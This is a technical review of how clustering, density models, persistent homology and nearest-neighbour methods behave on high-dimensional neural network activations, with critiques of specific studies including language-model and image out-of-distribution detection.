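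The study used 9,181 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. For each layer, the researchers took the activation vector of the prompt's last token and estimated both the intrinsic dimension and the density with k = 16. They then compared the clusters with the questions' subjects and with the answer letters A to D.

| Model | Subject score, five examples | Clusters with over 80% from one subject | Answer score, fine-tuned | Answer score, few-shot |
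|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.82 | 75 of 77, at layer 4 | about 0.25 | below 0.05 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.72 | 53 of 69, at layer 7 | about 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.63 | 43 of 53, at layer 5 | about 0.2 | below 0.05 |

Without worked examples, the subject score stayed below 0.27. With five examples, Llama 3 8B had clusters for most subjects within its first few layers. Related subjects were close together in the tree of saddles, with medicine and biology on one branch and mathematics, physics and chemistry on another. The subject score for Llama 3 8B also exceeded 0.8 on a second set of about 6,700 questions from other sources.

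These groups are real, but they may partly reflect repeated text in the prompts. Doimo and colleagues drew the worked examples from a part of MMLU that has only five questions per subject. If each prompt used examples from its own subject, as is standard for MMLU, every five-example prompt for a subject contained the same five questions, although the order could vary. The clusters could then form because the prompts share most of their words, even if the model does not represent the subject itself. Using examples from unrelated subjects in every prompt would help distinguish these explanations. Related subjects are also close together, which shared examples can't easily explain, though similar vocabulary could.

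Fine-tuning mainly affected the second half of the network, where clusters began to correspond to answer letters. A comparison of neighbour lists, which doesn't use density estimates, also showed larger changes there. In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the share of neighbours common to the original and fine-tuned models fell from about 0.5 to about 0.3 between layers 13 and 17.

The answer scores look low, but the highest achievable score may also be low. If the reference is the correct letter, clusters that perfectly separated the answers of a model with 65% accuracy would score about 0.28, assuming that the letters are equally common and the errors are evenly spread. Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, which has that accuracy, came close to 0.28.

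The few-shot version of the same model was just as accurate, and it produces its answer from the last token's vector, so that vector must contain the information about the answer by the final layer. However, the answer score stayed below 0.05, and a single cluster contained 70% of the points in the last layers. Doimo and colleagues explain that the model can separate answers with a linear boundary even if many activations lie near it. In that case, there is no gap between the answers, so the clustering misses the distinction that determines the model's output.

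Many of the other assignments are also doubtful because the algorithm did not classify the points as core points. In the first half of Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the points were core points with few-shot prompts, compared with only about 20% without examples or after fine-tuning. The low subject scores in those two conditions may therefore be partly due to unreliable clustering rather than a lack of subject information.

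### What a match with labels can establish

The clusters' agreement with the labels is evidence that the groups are real, because the algorithm never used the labels. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce 75 of 77 clusters that each consist mainly of one subject. But this agreement doesn't validate the density values, because the clustering hardly uses them.

With a fixed k, the ranking of points by density doesn't depend on the exponent, and steps 2 to 4 use only that ranking. If Doimo and colleagues had used 4,096 as the exponent instead of 14, only the merging in step 5 would have changed.

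At Z = 0, nothing merges and the exponent has no effect on the clusters. Doimo and colleagues repeated their analysis with Z = 0 and Z = 4, and the clusters from five-example prompts remained fairly stable. This stability makes the subject clusters more credible, since they don't depend on accurate densities. It also means the same clusters, with the same agreement scores, could have come from density estimates wrong by a factor of a million.

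Doimo and colleagues acknowledge that density estimation is delicate in high dimensions. The layers they studied had intrinsic dimensions of 4 to 22, mostly below 16, and they cite earlier tests in which density estimates were reliable up to 15 to 20 dimensions. By Silverman's standard, 9,181 points are enough for only six dimensions. Density estimation is less difficult for the subject clusters than for the answer clusters, because the subject clusters appear in early layers, before the intrinsic dimension peaks around layer 16.

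Labels also can't show whether the clusters are complete. A researcher who compares clusters with exam subjects learns nothing about groups based on question length or writing style. A cluster that matches the labels poorly can still be real. At ResNet152's input layer, for example, the light and dark images form real groups that have little to do with the categories.

### Tiling activation space with Gaussians

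Another way to avoid the enormous samples that free density estimation needs is to assume what the density looks like. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, used a mixture of factor analysers, which describes the activations as many overlapping Gaussian regions:

$$p(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \pi_j\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(x \mid \mu_j,\; W_j W_j^{\top} + \Psi\right).$$

Here $\pi_j$ is the share of activations in region j, $\mu_j$ is the region's centre, and the ten columns of $W_j$ are the main directions in which its activations vary. Ψ accounts for independent noise in each coordinate and is the same for all regions.

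In a layer with 4,096 coordinates, the model uses 45,056 numbers for the centre and ten directions of a region, whereas an unrestricted covariance matrix alone would take about 8.4 million. The number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, so the model avoids exponential growth in the required sample size. But it can be badly wrong if the activations within a region are not roughly Gaussian.

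Shafran and colleagues trained 12 of these models on two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions. Each was trained on 100 million activations from text in The Pile, a large collection of documents, so even those with 32,000 regions averaged about 3,000 activations per region.

Some regions were narrow, covering a single word in different contexts, such as "National", while others covered a broad theme, such as film genres. Narrow regions were more common in Gemma and broad ones in Llama. The researchers chose the number of regions, so it is not evidence of how many groups the network has. Increasing the number made a larger share of them narrow. A theme such as emotions often spanned several neighbouring regions. Of 670 regions examined in the models with 8,000 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest regions, according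 to a language model that judged example texts.

Shafran and colleagues also tested whether the regions helped locate and change information in the network. Their main comparison was with sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. One test measured how well each method isolated the part of an activation that carries a particular fact, such as which continent a place is in. For continents in Gemma, the mixture model scored 85.7, compared with 71.7 for the sparse autoencoder and 84.2 for the leading method that learns from labelled examples.

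The centres alone did just as well on the continent test, but removing the directions lowered the score from 80 to 39 on a test about the position of the correct answer in multiple-choice questions. The directions within a region therefore contain information that its centre does not.

In a third test, the researchers moved activations towards the centre of a region and rated the resulting text for fluency and how well it matched the region's theme. In Gemma, the median score was about twice that of the sparse autoencoder. In Llama, it was about a third higher at one of the two layers, but not at the other.

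These results show that the centres and directions are useful, but provide indirect evidence about the density. Moving an activation towards a centre can work if the centre is well placed, even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. The k-means algorithm, which Shafran and colleagues used to choose the starting centres, finds such locations without estimating a density. The steering scores also didn't improve consistently with more regions, although a mixture with more regions can describe a density in more detail.

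A more direct test is to calculate the probability that the model assigns to activations left out of training. This can show that one density model is better than another, but not that the better one is accurate. Small errors also accumulate over thousands of coordinates. If the log likelihoods of an activation under two regions differ by only 0.01 per coordinate, the total difference over 4,096 coordinates is about 41, which makes the activation about 6 × 10¹⁷ times as likely under one region as under the other. A slight error in the model can therefore make an activation seem almost certain to belong to one region.

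### A diffusion model of activations

Diffusion models make weaker assumptions about the shape of the density. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (February 2026) describes diffusion models that learned from one billion activations of language models. During training, a network receives an activation vector with Gaussian noise added and tries to recover the original. If y is the noisy vector and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the best possible reconstruction on average is

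$$y + \sigma^2\,\nabla \log p_\sigma(y),$$

where $p_\sigma$ is the density of the noisy vectors and ∇ is the gradient, which points in the direction of steepest increase. A perfect model would therefore contain the slope of the log density at every location and noise level. The slope is zero at a density peak, so the model would return a vector there unchanged.

The training error fell steadily as the researchers used more computing power. They also used the model to correct activations they had altered to steer a language model's output. The corrected activations produced more fluent text, and the improvement grew as the training error fell. This is good evidence that the model learned which changes make an unusual activation more typical.

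It is weaker evidence about density peaks and the gaps between them. The training error is an average over activations that occur, and few occur in the gaps, so the model can be wrong there with little effect on the error. Noise also blurs the density, and two nearby peaks become one when σ is large compared with the distance between them. One billion activations are far too few to estimate a density in 20 dimensions without assumptions, so most of the estimate depends on those built into the network. Researchers could test these assumptions by training the same model on artificial data with known peaks and checking whether it recovers their heights and the saddles between them.

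## Does persistent homology recover the shape of activation data?

Persistent homology can recover the shape of high-dimensional data if the noise is small compared with that shape, but it can miss even a simple loop when it uses ordinary Euclidean distances. Studies of language-model activations have found differences between conditions rather than particular shapes, and simple summaries of distance may explain much of these differences.

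### Loops from distances

The construction in the seven-point example is a Vietoris–Rips complex. It fills every triangle, tetrahedron or higher-dimensional counterpart whose corners all lie within a distance r of each other. It uses only distances, so anything that distorts the distances also distorts the result.

The scale at which a loop appears is its birth, the scale at which triangles fill it is its death, and the difference between the two is its persistence. Suppose an analyst draws 1,000 random points from a circle of radius 1. The loop appears at about r = 0.05, when edges bridge the largest gap between neighbouring points. It dies at about 1.73, when triangles become large enough to reach across the centre. Its persistence is about 1.68, far more than that of any accidental loop.

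Noise adds false loops. Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023) illustrate this in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* with ten noisy points around a circle. A small false loop appears first and soon disappears, while the true loop appears later and lasts much longer.

### What the stability theorem guarantees

In 2007 Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer proved that small changes to the data cause only small changes to births and deaths. For a Vietoris–Rips complex, suppose that no distance between two points changes by more than δ. Every edge and triangle then appears at most δ earlier or later than before, and the theorem states that

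$$d_B(D, D') \le \delta.$$

Here D and D′ are the persistence diagrams, which list the birth and death of every feature before and after the change. The bottleneck distance $d_B$ is the largest shift in any birth or death when the features of the two diagrams are paired as closely as possible. An unpaired feature counts as a shift of half its persistence, so a loop with persistence above 2δ can't disappear.

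*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) cites this theorem when it calls persistent homology "provably robust to noise". But the guarantee depends on how far each point moves in total, not on the error in each coordinate. If every point moves by at most ε, the distance between two points can change by up to 2ε, so the theorem protects the circle's loop only while ε is below 0.42, a quarter of the loop's persistence.

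If each of d coordinates has an independent error with standard deviation σ, a typical point moves by σ√d. For all 1,000 points to stay within the limit, σ must be below about 0.045 in 50 dimensions and about 0.006 in 4,096. The loop may survive larger errors, because the theorem describes the worst case, but this is not guaranteed.

### A circle in 50 dimensions

Damrich and colleagues placed a circle of radius 1 in 50 dimensions and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every coordinate. In two dimensions, noise of that size would blur the circle without hiding it, but in 50 dimensions the noise alone puts two points about 0.25 × √100 = 2.5 apart, which is more than the circle's diameter of 2.

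The squared distances add, so two points on opposite sides of the circle are typically √(2.5² + 2²) = 3.2 apart, only 28% farther than two points that started in the same place. The table also applies the formula of Vandaele and colleagues for the chance that noise leaves two points in the correct order:

| True position of the farther point | True distance | Typical distance with noise, 50 dimensions | Chance that a point from the same place still looks closer, 50 dimensions | The same chance, 4,096 dimensions |
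|---|---|---|---|---|
| a quarter of the way round | 1.41 | 2.87 | 86% | 56% |
| a third of the way round | 1.73 | 3.04 | 94% | 59% |
| opposite | 2.00 | 3.20 | 97% | 61% |

Without noise, the loop dies at about 35 times the scale at which it is born. With noise, edges between neighbours and edges across the circle have similar lengths, so the true loop appears late, dies soon afterwards and is hard to tell from accidental loops. Damrich and colleagues point out that noise has a different effect in two dimensions, where it pushes a few points into the middle of the circle and triangles fill the hole early. In 50 dimensions no points lie in the middle, so removing outliers wouldn't help.

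They then compared Euclidean distance with twelve alternatives on five shapes, including a circle, a sphere and a torus. Each data set had 1,000 points in up to 50 dimensions, with noise of up to 0.35 per coordinate. For a shape with one loop, the score was the difference in persistence between the two most persistent loops, divided by the larger persistence. A score of 1 means that only one loop was detected. They set the score to zero if every loop's death value was less than 1.25 times its birth value.

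| Distance | Result on the circle in 50 dimensions |
|---|---|
| Euclidean | score falls to zero at noise of about 0.2 |
| Distance-to-measure, which increases distances for outliers | score falls to zero at about 0.15 |
| Fermat distance, which exaggerates large distances relative to small ones | about the same as Euclidean |
| Core distance, as in HDBSCAN | slightly better than Euclidean |
| Shortest path along the neighbour graph | slightly better than Euclidean |
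| Distance in a two-dimensional t-SNE or UMAP map | very good |
| Diffusion distance or effective resistance on the neighbour graph | excellent |

With noise fixed at 0.25, Euclidean distance no longer revealed the loop from about 30 dimensions upward. The two-dimensional maps are limited because they can't contain a void.

### Why the neighbour graph still shows the loop

The best methods use distances only to find each point's k nearest neighbours, then build a graph that joins two points if either is among the other's neighbours. At noise of 0.25 in 50 dimensions with k = 15, an approximate calculation gives only about 3% of a point's neighbours lying more than a quarter of the way round the circle from it, compared with 50% if the neighbours were random.

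That 3% is enough to distort shortest-path distances, because a single edge across the circle shortens the path between many pairs of points. Diffusion distance and effective resistance use random walks instead, so they depend on all the routes between two points.

A random walker moves at each step along a randomly chosen edge. Let $P^t_{im}$ be the probability that a walker who starts at point i is at point m after t steps. The diffusion distance between i and j compares where walkers from the two points end up:

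$$d_{ij}(t)^2 = \mathrm{vol}(G)\sum_m \frac{\left(P^t_{im}-P^t_{jm}\right)^2}{d_m},$$

where $d_m$ is the number of edges at m and vol(G) is the sum of those numbers over all points. Walkers from neighbouring points soon have almost the same distribution. Walkers from opposite sides of the circle do not, because few edges lead across.

Effective resistance treats each edge of the graph as a resistor in an electrical circuit. It equals the average number of steps a random walk takes from i to j and back, divided by vol(G). In large graphs it approaches $1/d_i + 1/d_j$, which depends only on how many edges each point has, so it is of almost no use to an analyst. Damrich and colleagues therefore used a corrected version that removes these local terms. They prove that the corrected version combines the squared diffusion distances for all walk lengths except the shortest.

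Adding ten random edges to the neighbour graph of a noisy circle in two dimensions changed the shortest paths drastically but hardly changed the effective resistances.

Neighbour ranks can therefore preserve a shape that raw distances have lost, but the same noise in 4,096 dimensions would leave the ranks only slightly better than chance (last column of the first table). No method that starts from the neighbour graph could do much with them. The sample also has to be dense. With 1,000 points on the torus, effective resistance did no better than Euclidean distance and diffusion distance did poorly, but both beat Euclidean distance when the researchers sampled the torus more densely.

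The best evidence from real data comes from biology. Damrich and colleagues used six sets of gene-activity measurements from single cells, with between 10 and 5,156 dimensions. Biologists expect these data to contain loops, such as the cell division cycle. Diffusion distance and effective resistance scored higher than the other methods on all six sets. In malaria parasites, both found the two expected cycles with a score above 0.9. The scores are for each method's best settings, which an analyst couldn't choose without already knowing the answer. Some persistent loops were also probably wrong. Damrich and colleagues suggest applying the method to neural network activations, but acknowledge they have no proof that it overcomes the curse of dimensionality.

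### Few samples in many dimensions

Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues (2024) proved how ordinary persistent homology behaves as the number of dimensions d grows while the number of points n stays fixed. In their model, the true points vary in only s coordinates, with s smaller than n, and every coordinate contains independent noise of variance ν.

All pairwise distances then approach √(2νd), with fluctuations that do not grow with d. As d increases, loops in a Vietoris–Rips complex therefore appear and disappear at ever larger scales, while the persistence of each loop remains bounded. The resulting persistence diagram moves arbitrarily far from the true one.

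The result is worse with the Čech complex, a similar construction that fills a triangle only when balls of radius r around its three corners share a point. If all distances equal D, every edge appears at r = 0.5D, but the triangles fill only at r = 0.577D. This gap grows in proportion to √d, so loops that are pure noise become more persistent as the dimension d increases. A set of 100 equidistant points would produce 4,851 such loops.

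As a remedy, Hiraoka and colleagues propose projecting the data onto its first s principal components and rescaling the results. They prove that the error in the Vietoris–Rips diagram then stays bounded as d grows. The analyst must know s, and the proof assumes Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every coordinate.

A bound on the error is also a much weaker guarantee than a correct diagram. One step of the proof shows that the diagram of the compressed data approaches the diagram of the compressed noise alone. In the limit, the remedy keeps the births and deaths within a reasonable range but loses the original shape. Damrich and colleagues found that it performed worse than their graph distances.

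Language-model studies often have fewer points than coordinates, as in this theorem, but activations don't have independent noise of equal size in every coordinate. If most of the unwanted variation lies in a few dozen directions, the example of the circle in 50 dimensions is a better guide than the infinite-dimensional limit.

### Loops and components in small classifiers

*Topology of Deep Neural Networks* (Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim, 2020), the best-known early study of activations, was little affected by this problem because its networks were narrow. Naitzat and colleagues trained the networks to separate two classes of points almost perfectly, then tracked the shape of each class through the layers using Betti numbers, which count a shape's components, loops and voids.

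In one example, the red class consisted of five separate discs in a square. A network with three neurons in every layer reduced these to one component. Naitzat and colleagues reported similar reductions in more than 10,000 experiments on simulated and real data, and similar profiles when they retrained the same network. They concluded that networks classify by simplifying topology. Damrich and colleagues say that Naitzat's team measured distances by shortest paths on the neighbour graph.

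Some of the simplification must come from the measurement. Naitzat and colleagues note that a layer with the smooth tanh activation function preserves topology, yet the measured Betti numbers also fell in tanh networks, though more slowly than in networks with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. They attribute the fall in tanh networks to rounding errors. A change in geometry could also explain it. If a layer squeezes a ring until its opposite sides are closer together than the neighbourhood scale, the loop no longer shows up in the measurement, even though the surface still has it.

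Beshkov (2025), in *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, counts holes without using distances between activations. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and applies a single linear map plus a constant in each. The topology can change only where the network gives different inputs the same output. Beshkov uses linear programming to find outputs that different regions share, joins the corresponding inputs, and counts the holes in the result.

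By this count, topology simplified much more gradually through the layers than in the earlier study. The method needs a good estimate of the inputs' topology and requires too much computation to be practical when the inputs have many dimensions, so it can't yet answer the question for language models.

The survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) notes that Naitzat and colleagues used simpler networks for the real data than for the simulated shapes. On the real data, both the number of topological features and their persistence fell through the layers. Nobody knows the true Betti numbers of real data, so lower persistence could mean either that the network has closed holes or that it has packed the points more tightly.

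### Barcodes of language-model activations

More recent studies use point clouds with thousands of coordinates. They summarise each barcode, the list of births and deaths, with statistics such as the average death, the number of loops and the evenness of the persistences. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 41 statistics as Fay and colleagues.

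| | Fay and colleagues | Malhotra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | six, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters | four, with 1 to 7 billion parameters |
| Points per barcode | 4,096 last-token activations | 160 last-token activations, from a cloud of 250 |
| Barcodes | 64 per condition and layer | 64 per cloud |
| Coordinates | typically 4,096 | 4,096 in Mistral 7B, the largest model |
| Distance | Euclidean | Euclidean |
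| Treatment of the statistics | drop those that correlate strongly with others | standardise within each model |
| Checks | different sample sizes, linear classifiers | Gaussian clouds, shuffled training order, plain geometric measures, repeated runs |

Fay and colleagues compared ordinary inputs with inputs with planted instructions. A logistic regression on the barcode statistics separated the two conditions perfectly in every model. The most informative statistic was usually the average death of the components, which was higher for inputs with planted instructions.

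This statistic can be computed without topology. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *TIPS* that the deaths of the components are the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of edges that connects all the points. In the seven-point example, those lengths are 3, 4, 10, 10, 11.0 and 20, and their average is 9.7. A higher average means that the points lie farther from their neighbours.

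The loops changed in much the same way. In Mistral's last layer, planted instructions delayed the average birth by 14.7 and the average death by 15.1, but increased persistence by only 0.3. Most of the change was therefore a shift to larger distances, as would happen if the points were more spread out.

Uniform stretching can't be the whole explanation, because it would leave the number of loops unchanged. Mistral's last layer had about 166 fewer loops with planted instructions, while the last layer of Phi-3-mini, the smallest model, had 136 more. But these counts can include loops that don't correspond to real holes. Malhotra and colleagues found about 238 loops in Gaussian clouds with the same number of points and coordinates as their data, although a Gaussian distribution has no holes.

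The perfect accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds, because each barcode describes 4,096 inputs. If the mean of some quantity differed between the conditions by a tenth of its standard deviation, a classifier given the quantity for one input would be right about 52% of the time, while a classifier given the quantity's average over 4,096 independent inputs would be right 99.9% of the time.

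Fay and colleagues compared their results with linear classifiers that labelled single activations. This is a harder task, but the best classifier still reached 99.5% accuracy in the first layer and 100% in the others tested. The training and test barcodes also share inputs, because each condition required 64 samples of 4,096, or 262,144 draws, from just over 62,000 examples.

### Changes during fine-tuning

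Malhotra and colleagues used barcodes to follow four models through fine-tuning on helpful responses, harmless responses or a mixture. They measured how much the loops changed between successive saved copies of each model. The changes were concentrated early in training, and in 11 of 12 cases the concentration was greater than expected from shuffling the order of the copies.

The Gaussian control used by Malhotra and colleagues shows how little persistence entropy can reveal. This statistic measures how evenly the total persistence is spread over the bars. For the components of a 160-point Gaussian cloud it was about 5.07, and the values for fine-tuned models were close to this. A cloud of 160 points has 159 component bars that end, so the entropy can be at most ln 159, which is also about 5.07. Even if the bar lengths varied by 20% around their average, the entropy would fall only to about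 5.05. Malhotra and colleagues therefore rely on changes in many statistics together, not on the entropy alone.

Malhotra and colleagues also tracked the centre of the cloud, its total variance and its average pairwise distance. All three changed in the same early burst, so persistent homology isn't needed to detect it. The loops kept changing after these measures had settled, which they take as evidence of reorganisation that the simpler measures miss. The barcodes do seem to contain extra information, but it may not be about the shape of the data. When most loops are accidental, small movements of individual points keep creating and destroying them, even if the cloud's centre and spread stay the same.

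The evidence that the three training objectives produce different shapes is weaker. With three repeated runs per objective, the early trajectories were statistically indistinguishable in all three models tested (p-values from 0.92 to 0.998). The reported differences at the end of training come from one run per objective, which is too few for the permutation test.

Malhotra and colleagues do not count the 64 subsamples as independent evidence, because two samples of 160 from the same 250 prompts share about 102 prompts on average. Treating them as independent made the differences look far more significant than they were.

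### When would a result need real topology?

Barcode statistics can be useful for classification even when every loop is accidental, as long as they reliably separate two conditions on new data. Jiang and colleagues, for example, computed seven statistics from the tokens of a single question to detect whether the question was ambiguous. Averaged over eight models, the statistics scored 78.6 out of 100, and a method using seven selected neurons scored 75.5. Three of the seven statistics summarise the deaths of components, which are distances between tokens, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the loops helped.

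Persistent homology can reliably detect a loop in the data only if the loop is larger than the spacing between samples, and that spacing is wide in high dimensions. In an evenly filled 20-dimensional ball, the point nearest the centre is typically 78% of the way to the edge with 160 samples and 66% with 4,096. Samples of these sizes could reveal a ring-shaped cloud but not a small hole inside a solid one. Fay and colleagues still classified activations perfectly in the middle and last layers of Mistral with samples of only 100 points, which suggests that the classifier relied on coarse differences.

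Unrelated variation can also hide a real loop, as in the earlier example of a circle among 4,094 other coordinates. Even 20 other directions can hide one. If a layer represents the hour of the day on a circle of radius 1, and each of those directions has a standard deviation of 1, an activation is closer to another from the same hour than to one from the opposite hour only about 60% of the time. The neighbour graph would be of little help here either.

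Averaging the activations for each hour could recover this loop. With 100 activations per hour, the unrelated variation in each average has a standard deviation of 0.1 per direction if the texts are independent. This variation would separate two averages by only about 0.6, while the loop's diameter is 2, so the loop would be easy to detect with ordinary Euclidean distance. But the analyst would have to suspect in advance that the hour of the day matters.

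## How well do nearest-neighbour methods on activations perform?

Nearest-neighbour methods perform well on tasks that only require inputs of the same kind to lie closer together than inputs of different kinds. They classify images almost as accurately as trained classifiers, and they detect unfamiliar inputs unless those inputs closely resemble familiar ones. Because these tasks have known answers, we can use the scores to check whether neighbours are informative despite the large number of coordinates.

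### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A network trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object assigns one of them to any image, even an image of something else. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) proposes detecting such images by their distance from the training data. The analyst takes each training image's activation vector from the layer before the output and normalises it. For a new image, the analyst does the same and measures the distance $r_k$ to the kth nearest training vector. If $r_k$ is above a threshold, the image counts as unfamiliar. Analysts set the threshold using only familiar images, usually so that 95% of them pass.

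Detectors are usually scored by their false positive rate, which is the share of unfamiliar images they accept when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Lower is better, and random guessing would score 95%.

Sun and colleagues compared their method with two older ones. One uses the probability that the network gives its top class, and treats low confidence as a sign of an unfamiliar image. The other uses the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class centre,

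$$\min_c\,(x-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_c),$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average vector of class c and Σ is the covariance matrix within classes, which all classes share. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ reduces the weight of directions in which images of the same class already vary a lot.

| Training data | Coordinates | Training method | k-NN | Mahalanobis | Top-class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
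| CIFAR-10 | 512 | standard | 29.2% | 37.9% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | contrastive | 11.1% | 16.5% | – |
| ImageNet | 2,048 | standard | 54.7% | 87.4% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | 2,048 | contrastive | 38.5% | 63.2% | – |

Contrastive training pulls images of the same class together and pushes other images away. It lowered the k-NN false positive rate on both data sets without changing the number of coordinates, so the arrangement of the vectors must matter too. The CIFAR-10 comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the contrastive network trained for five times as many passes through the data.

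Normalising the vectors was essential. Without it, the false positive rate of the contrastive ImageNet network rose to about 99%, worse than guessing. Familiar images had longer vectors than unfamiliar ones, so two familiar images could be far apart in Euclidean distance even when their vectors pointed in similar directions.

The best k was 1,000 with all 1.28 million ImageNet images and 10 with a random 1% of them. Both neighbourhoods contain the same share of the data and have the same typical radius, which explains why discarding 99% of the images hardly changed the results. This share is also close to the size of one ImageNet class, so the detector worked best at a scale where a neighbourhood could include most of a class and the order of individual neighbours matters little.

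Sun and colleagues justify their method as a form of density estimation. For normalised vectors with 2,048 coordinates, the density estimate depends on $r_k$ raised to the power 2,047. But the detector only compares $r_k$ with a threshold, so its success, like that of density-peak clustering, doesn't show that the density estimates are accurate.

### Results in newer benchmarks

Later comparisons were less favourable to k-NN. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested 44 ImageNet classifiers on five collections of unfamiliar images. They also introduced a version of the Mahalanobis method, Mahalanobis++, that normalises the vectors first. The table gives the false positive rates for one network, SwinV2-B, with 1,024 coordinates, and the averages for all 44:

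| Unfamiliar images | Top-class probability | k-NN | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | 21.1% | 6.8% | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| OpenImage-O (varied objects) | 32.5% | 18.5% | 23.2% | 9.7% |
| Textures | 51.7% | 35.4% | 41.5% | 28.7% |
| NINCO (objects checked by hand) | 48.2% | 57.2% | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| SSB-hard (close relatives of known classes) | 63.8% | 82.3% | 81.4% | 62.0% |
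| **Average, 44 networks** | 52.7% | 48.9% | 42.5% | 34.9% |

On average over the five collections, k-NN beat top-class probability on 35 of the 44 networks, but Mahalanobis++ beat k-NN on all 44. A likely reason is that k-NN gives every direction the same weight, so differences in lighting or pose within a class can hide the difference between a familiar object and an unfamiliar one.

Mahalanobis++ gives those differences less weight by assuming that every class has the same Gaussian shape. With 1,024 coordinates, the shared covariance matrix contains about 525,000 separate numbers, which an analyst can estimate from 1.28 million images. The count grows only with the square of the number of coordinates.

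The ordinary Mahalanobis method is much less dependable than Mahalanobis++. In SwinV2-B, it assigned small distances to images with short activation vectors, whether or not the images were familiar. Plain black or single-colour images often produce short vectors, so the method could wrongly classify them as familiar. It failed 10 of 17 tests with simple synthetic images in a SwinV2 network, while Mahalanobis++ failed none.

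Normalisation also explains some of the early advantage of k-NN, since Sun and colleagues normalised the vectors for k-NN. On a contrastively trained ResNet-50, Müller and Hein measured 95.5% for ordinary Mahalanobis, 44.5% for Mahalanobis++ and 47.0% for k-NN. But the Mahalanobis method that Sun and colleagues applied to contrastive networks already included normalisation, and it still did worse than k-NN. The two papers used different test images and different trained networks, which could explain the disagreement.

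k-NN can still do well on newer networks. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, published in 2025, gives results for a version of the DINOv2 image model with 768 coordinates. Averaged over four collections of unfamiliar images, k-NN had a false positive rate of 28%, compared with 46% for top-class probability, according to *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

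### Unfamiliar inputs that look familiar

Unfamiliar inputs are hardest to detect when they resemble a known class. *BootOOD* (2025) notes that detectors applied to an already trained network often stop improving on such inputs. In the SwinV2-B results above, k-NN accepted 7% of the plant images but 82% of the close relatives of known classes.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) introduces an even harder test, made up of 655 mislabelled images from ImageNet's own validation set that show none of its 1,000 classes. One is a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled "electric ray". The researchers tried 21 detectors on eight image classifiers, and k-NN was not the best detector for any of them. The best pairing of classifier and detector, DINOv3-7B with a method related to Mahalanobis++, accepted 64.4% of the unfamiliar images as familiar.

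The activation vectors may nevertheless contain enough information to separate these images. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested networks that represent images and text in the same space, so an image's vector can be compared with a name's. With only ImageNet's class names, these networks accepted 72% to 87% of the unfamiliar images. When the researchers added the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, the average acceptance rate fell to 13.8%. Nobody has those names in practice, but the result shows that an image can be close to familiar data and still be distinguishable from it.

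*CORE* (2026) attributes some of k-NN's errors to hubs, which can make unfamiliar inputs appear close to familiar clusters. Hubs are a plausible cause, but similar-looking classes could produce the same errors without them. Researchers would need to check whether the neighbours of wrongly accepted images are hubs to tell the two explanations apart.

### Far from the training data but correctly classified

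A large distance from the training data doesn't necessarily mean that the network will make a mistake. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained networks to recognise ten kinds of vehicle in simulated radar images with heavy added noise. They then applied the k-NN detector to vectors with 256 coordinates, setting the threshold so that about 1% of images like the training data would be flagged. The ranges cover four networks, with k = 1:

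| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with the same kind of noise | 1.3–1.6% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without added noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real radar images | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, from a higher angle, two kinds of vehicle | 82–96% | 26–81% |

The detector flagged far more of the clean simulated images than of the real ones, even though the networks classified the clean images more accurately. Removing the noise apparently moved the vectors away from the training data without moving them across class boundaries.

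The distances were still informative within the third group. In each of the four networks, accuracy was lower for the flagged real images (52% to 78%) than for the unflagged ones (76% to 92%). But across all 50 networks that Rainey and colleagues trained, the share of images that passed the detector correlated only weakly with accuracy on the real images (0.36), and the correlation was not statistically significant for the other groups. They conclude that the detector is not a good substitute for measuring accuracy. It may also need retesting in each new field. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl et al., 2026) cites medical and industrial benchmarks in which many detectors performed very differently than in their original settings.

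### Testing the effect of dimension directly

Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022), in *Far Away in the Deep Space*, tested whether the number of coordinates affected k-NN. They used k-NN to find unexpected objects, such as animals, in road scenes. Each activation vector described a small patch of an image. A patch's score was its vector's average distance to the three nearest of 100,000 training vectors.

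The distances didn't collapse to a single value, and k-NN worked much better in some networks than in others. On one set of road scenes, k-NN reached an average precision of 79.5 out of 100 with a vision transformer, compared with 56.4 for a score based on the network's output. With ResNet-50, k-NN reached 27.8 and the output-based score reached 28.6.

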